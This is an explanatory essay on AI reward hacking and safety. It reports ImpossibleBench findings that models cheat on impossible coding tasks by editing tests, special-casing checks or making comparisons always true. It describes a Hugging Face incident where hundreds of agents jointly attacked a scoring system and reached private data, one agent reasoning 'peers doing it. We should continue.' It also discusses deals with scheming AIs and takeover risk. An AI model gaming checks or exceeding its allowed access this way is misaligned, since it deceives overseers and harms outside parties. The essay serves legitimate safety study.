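An AI agent's natural alternative to cheating is to do the task properly, so if the task is impossible, the agent can only cheat or fail.

*ImpossibleBench* measures what models do in this situation. The researchers took programming tasks from two established tests and used a language model to make the automatic checks contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected answer. If the instructions asked for a function that doubles a number, a check might require it to turn 2 into 5. In the other version, they kept the correct check and added a contradictory one, so no ordinary program could pass both. Because they told the models that the written instructions took priority, any pass was cheating.

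GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger software tasks when one check expected a wrong answer, and on 54% when the checks contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one check expected a wrong answer, it cheated on 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

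Models cheated in different ways. Claude models mostly edited the checks, although they were told not to. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, also wrote programs that recognized the check and returned the answer needed to pass, or that made any comparison return true. When Zhong and colleagues stopped models from editing the checks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because it had relied mainly on that method. Models that knew other methods could still use them, so blocking one method works best on a system with few alternatives, as it does with human fraudsters.

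Changing the instructions took almost no effort and sometimes worked better. On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if it found a faulty check. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Under the loosest instructions, the models had to both follow the written description and pass every check, so some of the cheating may have been a response to conflicting orders. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions no longer asked them to pass every check.

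The researchers also let models end a task by asking for human help. On the larger tasks with contradictory checks, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. The models received no reward for asking, so much of the cheating apparently happened because they had no acceptable way to stop.

The Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. One agent recognized that the attack went beyond what its instructions allowed, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

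Unsolved tasks are also the hardest, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the two sets of results suggest an easy defense that email providers don't have. Developers can remove impossible tasks where they find them and let agents admit failure on the rest. In training, admitting failure must also score higher on average than cheating, or the system will learn to ignore the option.

### Paying an AI system to cooperate

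In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest offering AI systems a better alternative to working against people. They start from the possibility that companies will build systems with human-level abilities and long-term goals that people don't share. People and AI systems might then attack each other because each fears that the other will attack. The article proposes giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can.

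With these rights, an AI system could earn something by cooperating. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small trades over a long period would be worth far more to both sides than a conflict. Suppose a day's trade is worth 1 unit to the system, and each day there is a 99.9% chance that trade will continue. The expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.999), or 1,000 units, so the system would do worse by a betrayal that brings in 50 units and ends all trade.

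The calculation changes if the system can win everything. Let p be its chance of taking control, W the value of control to the system, T the value of a deal, and k the chance that people keep their side of it. If a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing, it does better to accept the deal when:

k × T > p × W

How large T has to be depends on the system's goals. Suppose a deal offers the system $1 billion, and it expects people to keep their promises. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its wealth and it could seize $1,000 trillion, it should accept the deal only if its chance of seizing the money is below one in a million. If $1 billion would give it 95% of the most satisfaction it could ever have, it should accept unless its chance of success is above 95%. A commenter on the forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* makes a similar point, that the case for deals is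 extremely strong if some systems have limited wants.

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, proposed making deals with misaligned systems before they become powerful. A system with little chance of taking control may have no better option than to admit that it is misaligned and help people handle later, more dangerous systems. They didn't expect systems to accept if they were powerful enough to take over. Redwood Research published the proposal, which uses the example of an imagined company in 2028 that has automated software engineering but can't tell whether its models are working against it.

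Trust is an obstacle because a system that sees only a 10% chance of being paid needs an offer ten times as large as it would if payment were certain. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that both sides can complete and check in the near future, instead of relying on a distant promise.

People would struggle to trust the system too. If they pay for confessions, a harmless system may learn to say that it is misaligned. Paying more for convincing evidence would help, but a system's motives are hard to prove. A system that accepts a deal may also be repeating an answer that scored well in training. If a system is still in training, its goals could change before the payment arrives.

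Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on trade remaining valuable, and a system that can do everything people do gains less from trading with them. Peace can fail even when trade is valuable, as it did in Europe in 1914. Property would also give a misaligned system a larger budget. An attacker with honest income has something to lose, but he can spend that income on more attempts.

Nobody has tested such deals on a system that could seriously threaten people. *ImpossibleBench* tested a much weaker version, an option to ask for help, which worked well for two models but had only a small effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that an offer may need to suit the system that receives it.

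### Many small failures and one large one

Like spam that slips through a filter, much AI cheating does only minor harm. If a model edits a check instead of fixing a program, a programmer may lose an afternoon of work. The developer can correct the model or deactivate it, as OpenAI did with the research model after the July incident.

A catastrophic failure, such as losing control of a very capable system, is one that nobody can correct afterwards. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, and each task has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 31%. A defense that makes disasters 100 times rarer reduces this to about 0.4%. Raising attackers' costs can therefore help against catastrophic risks, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

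The remaining risk is also hard to estimate. A spam filter makes mistakes every day, and its owners use them to improve it. But to be 95% confident that an AI causes disasters less than once in a billion tasks, a developer would need about three billion tasks without a disaster. At a million tasks a day, this would take more than eight years, and companies would replace the system long before then.

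Copies of the same model also tend to fail together. An email provider can tolerate many spam messages because a mistake in one inbox has little effect on others. But when the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined the attack. When one agent can pass a trick to hundreds of others, a low average failure rate is a poor guide to how many will fail on the worst day.

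The July attack reached the working systems and private data of a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. That is a greater harm than a faked test result but far smaller than a catastrophe. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI, however, described it as a rare combination of impossible tasks and persistent agents that messaged each other. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

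### The dispute over the security mindset

If a single failure could be catastrophic, it matters whether anything is looking for one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that AI developers should think like the best computer security experts. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines an attack and blocks it, while someone with a security mindset tries to make safety depend on as few assumptions as possible, because any of them could be wrong.

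One of his examples is a website's password file. An ordinarily cautious designer might encrypt the file, but then has to assume that a thief can't also steal the key. A better designer stores only the output of a one-way formula, which lets the website check a password without recovering it. The file is then far less useful to a thief.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI because a powerful optimizer searches among a huge number of actions. A flaw that affects one action in a trillion hardly matters if actions are random, but it matters a great deal if the system is searching for the highest score and that action gives it. On this view, making most exploits difficult is not enough, because the system needs only one easy exploit, and a more capable system can find more of them.

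Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that computer security is a poor model for AI because security is unusual in having intelligent opponents who look for every flaw in a design. Training adjusts a network towards whatever scores well, and normally gives it no separate goal of defeating its designers. On this view, developers who avoid creating an adversary don't need a design that can withstand one.

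Yudkowsky, too, has argued that developers should not build a system that tries to get around its own safeguards and then rely on stopping it. The two positions differ on how easily training produces such a system by accident.

In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents searched for flaws in the scoring system for days, although nobody had told them to attack it and their instructions said that unapproved methods would fail. This one incident doesn't refute Pope's argument, which is about what training normally produces, but it shows that developers can't assume agents aren't searching for flaws.

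Other evidence from the same incident favors Pope. The agents searched mostly while working on tasks they could not solve honestly. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software from its products could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer. Clearer instructions would not stop a determined human attacker. OpenAI called these experiments preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks, which is acceptable only if none of them can do irreversible harm.
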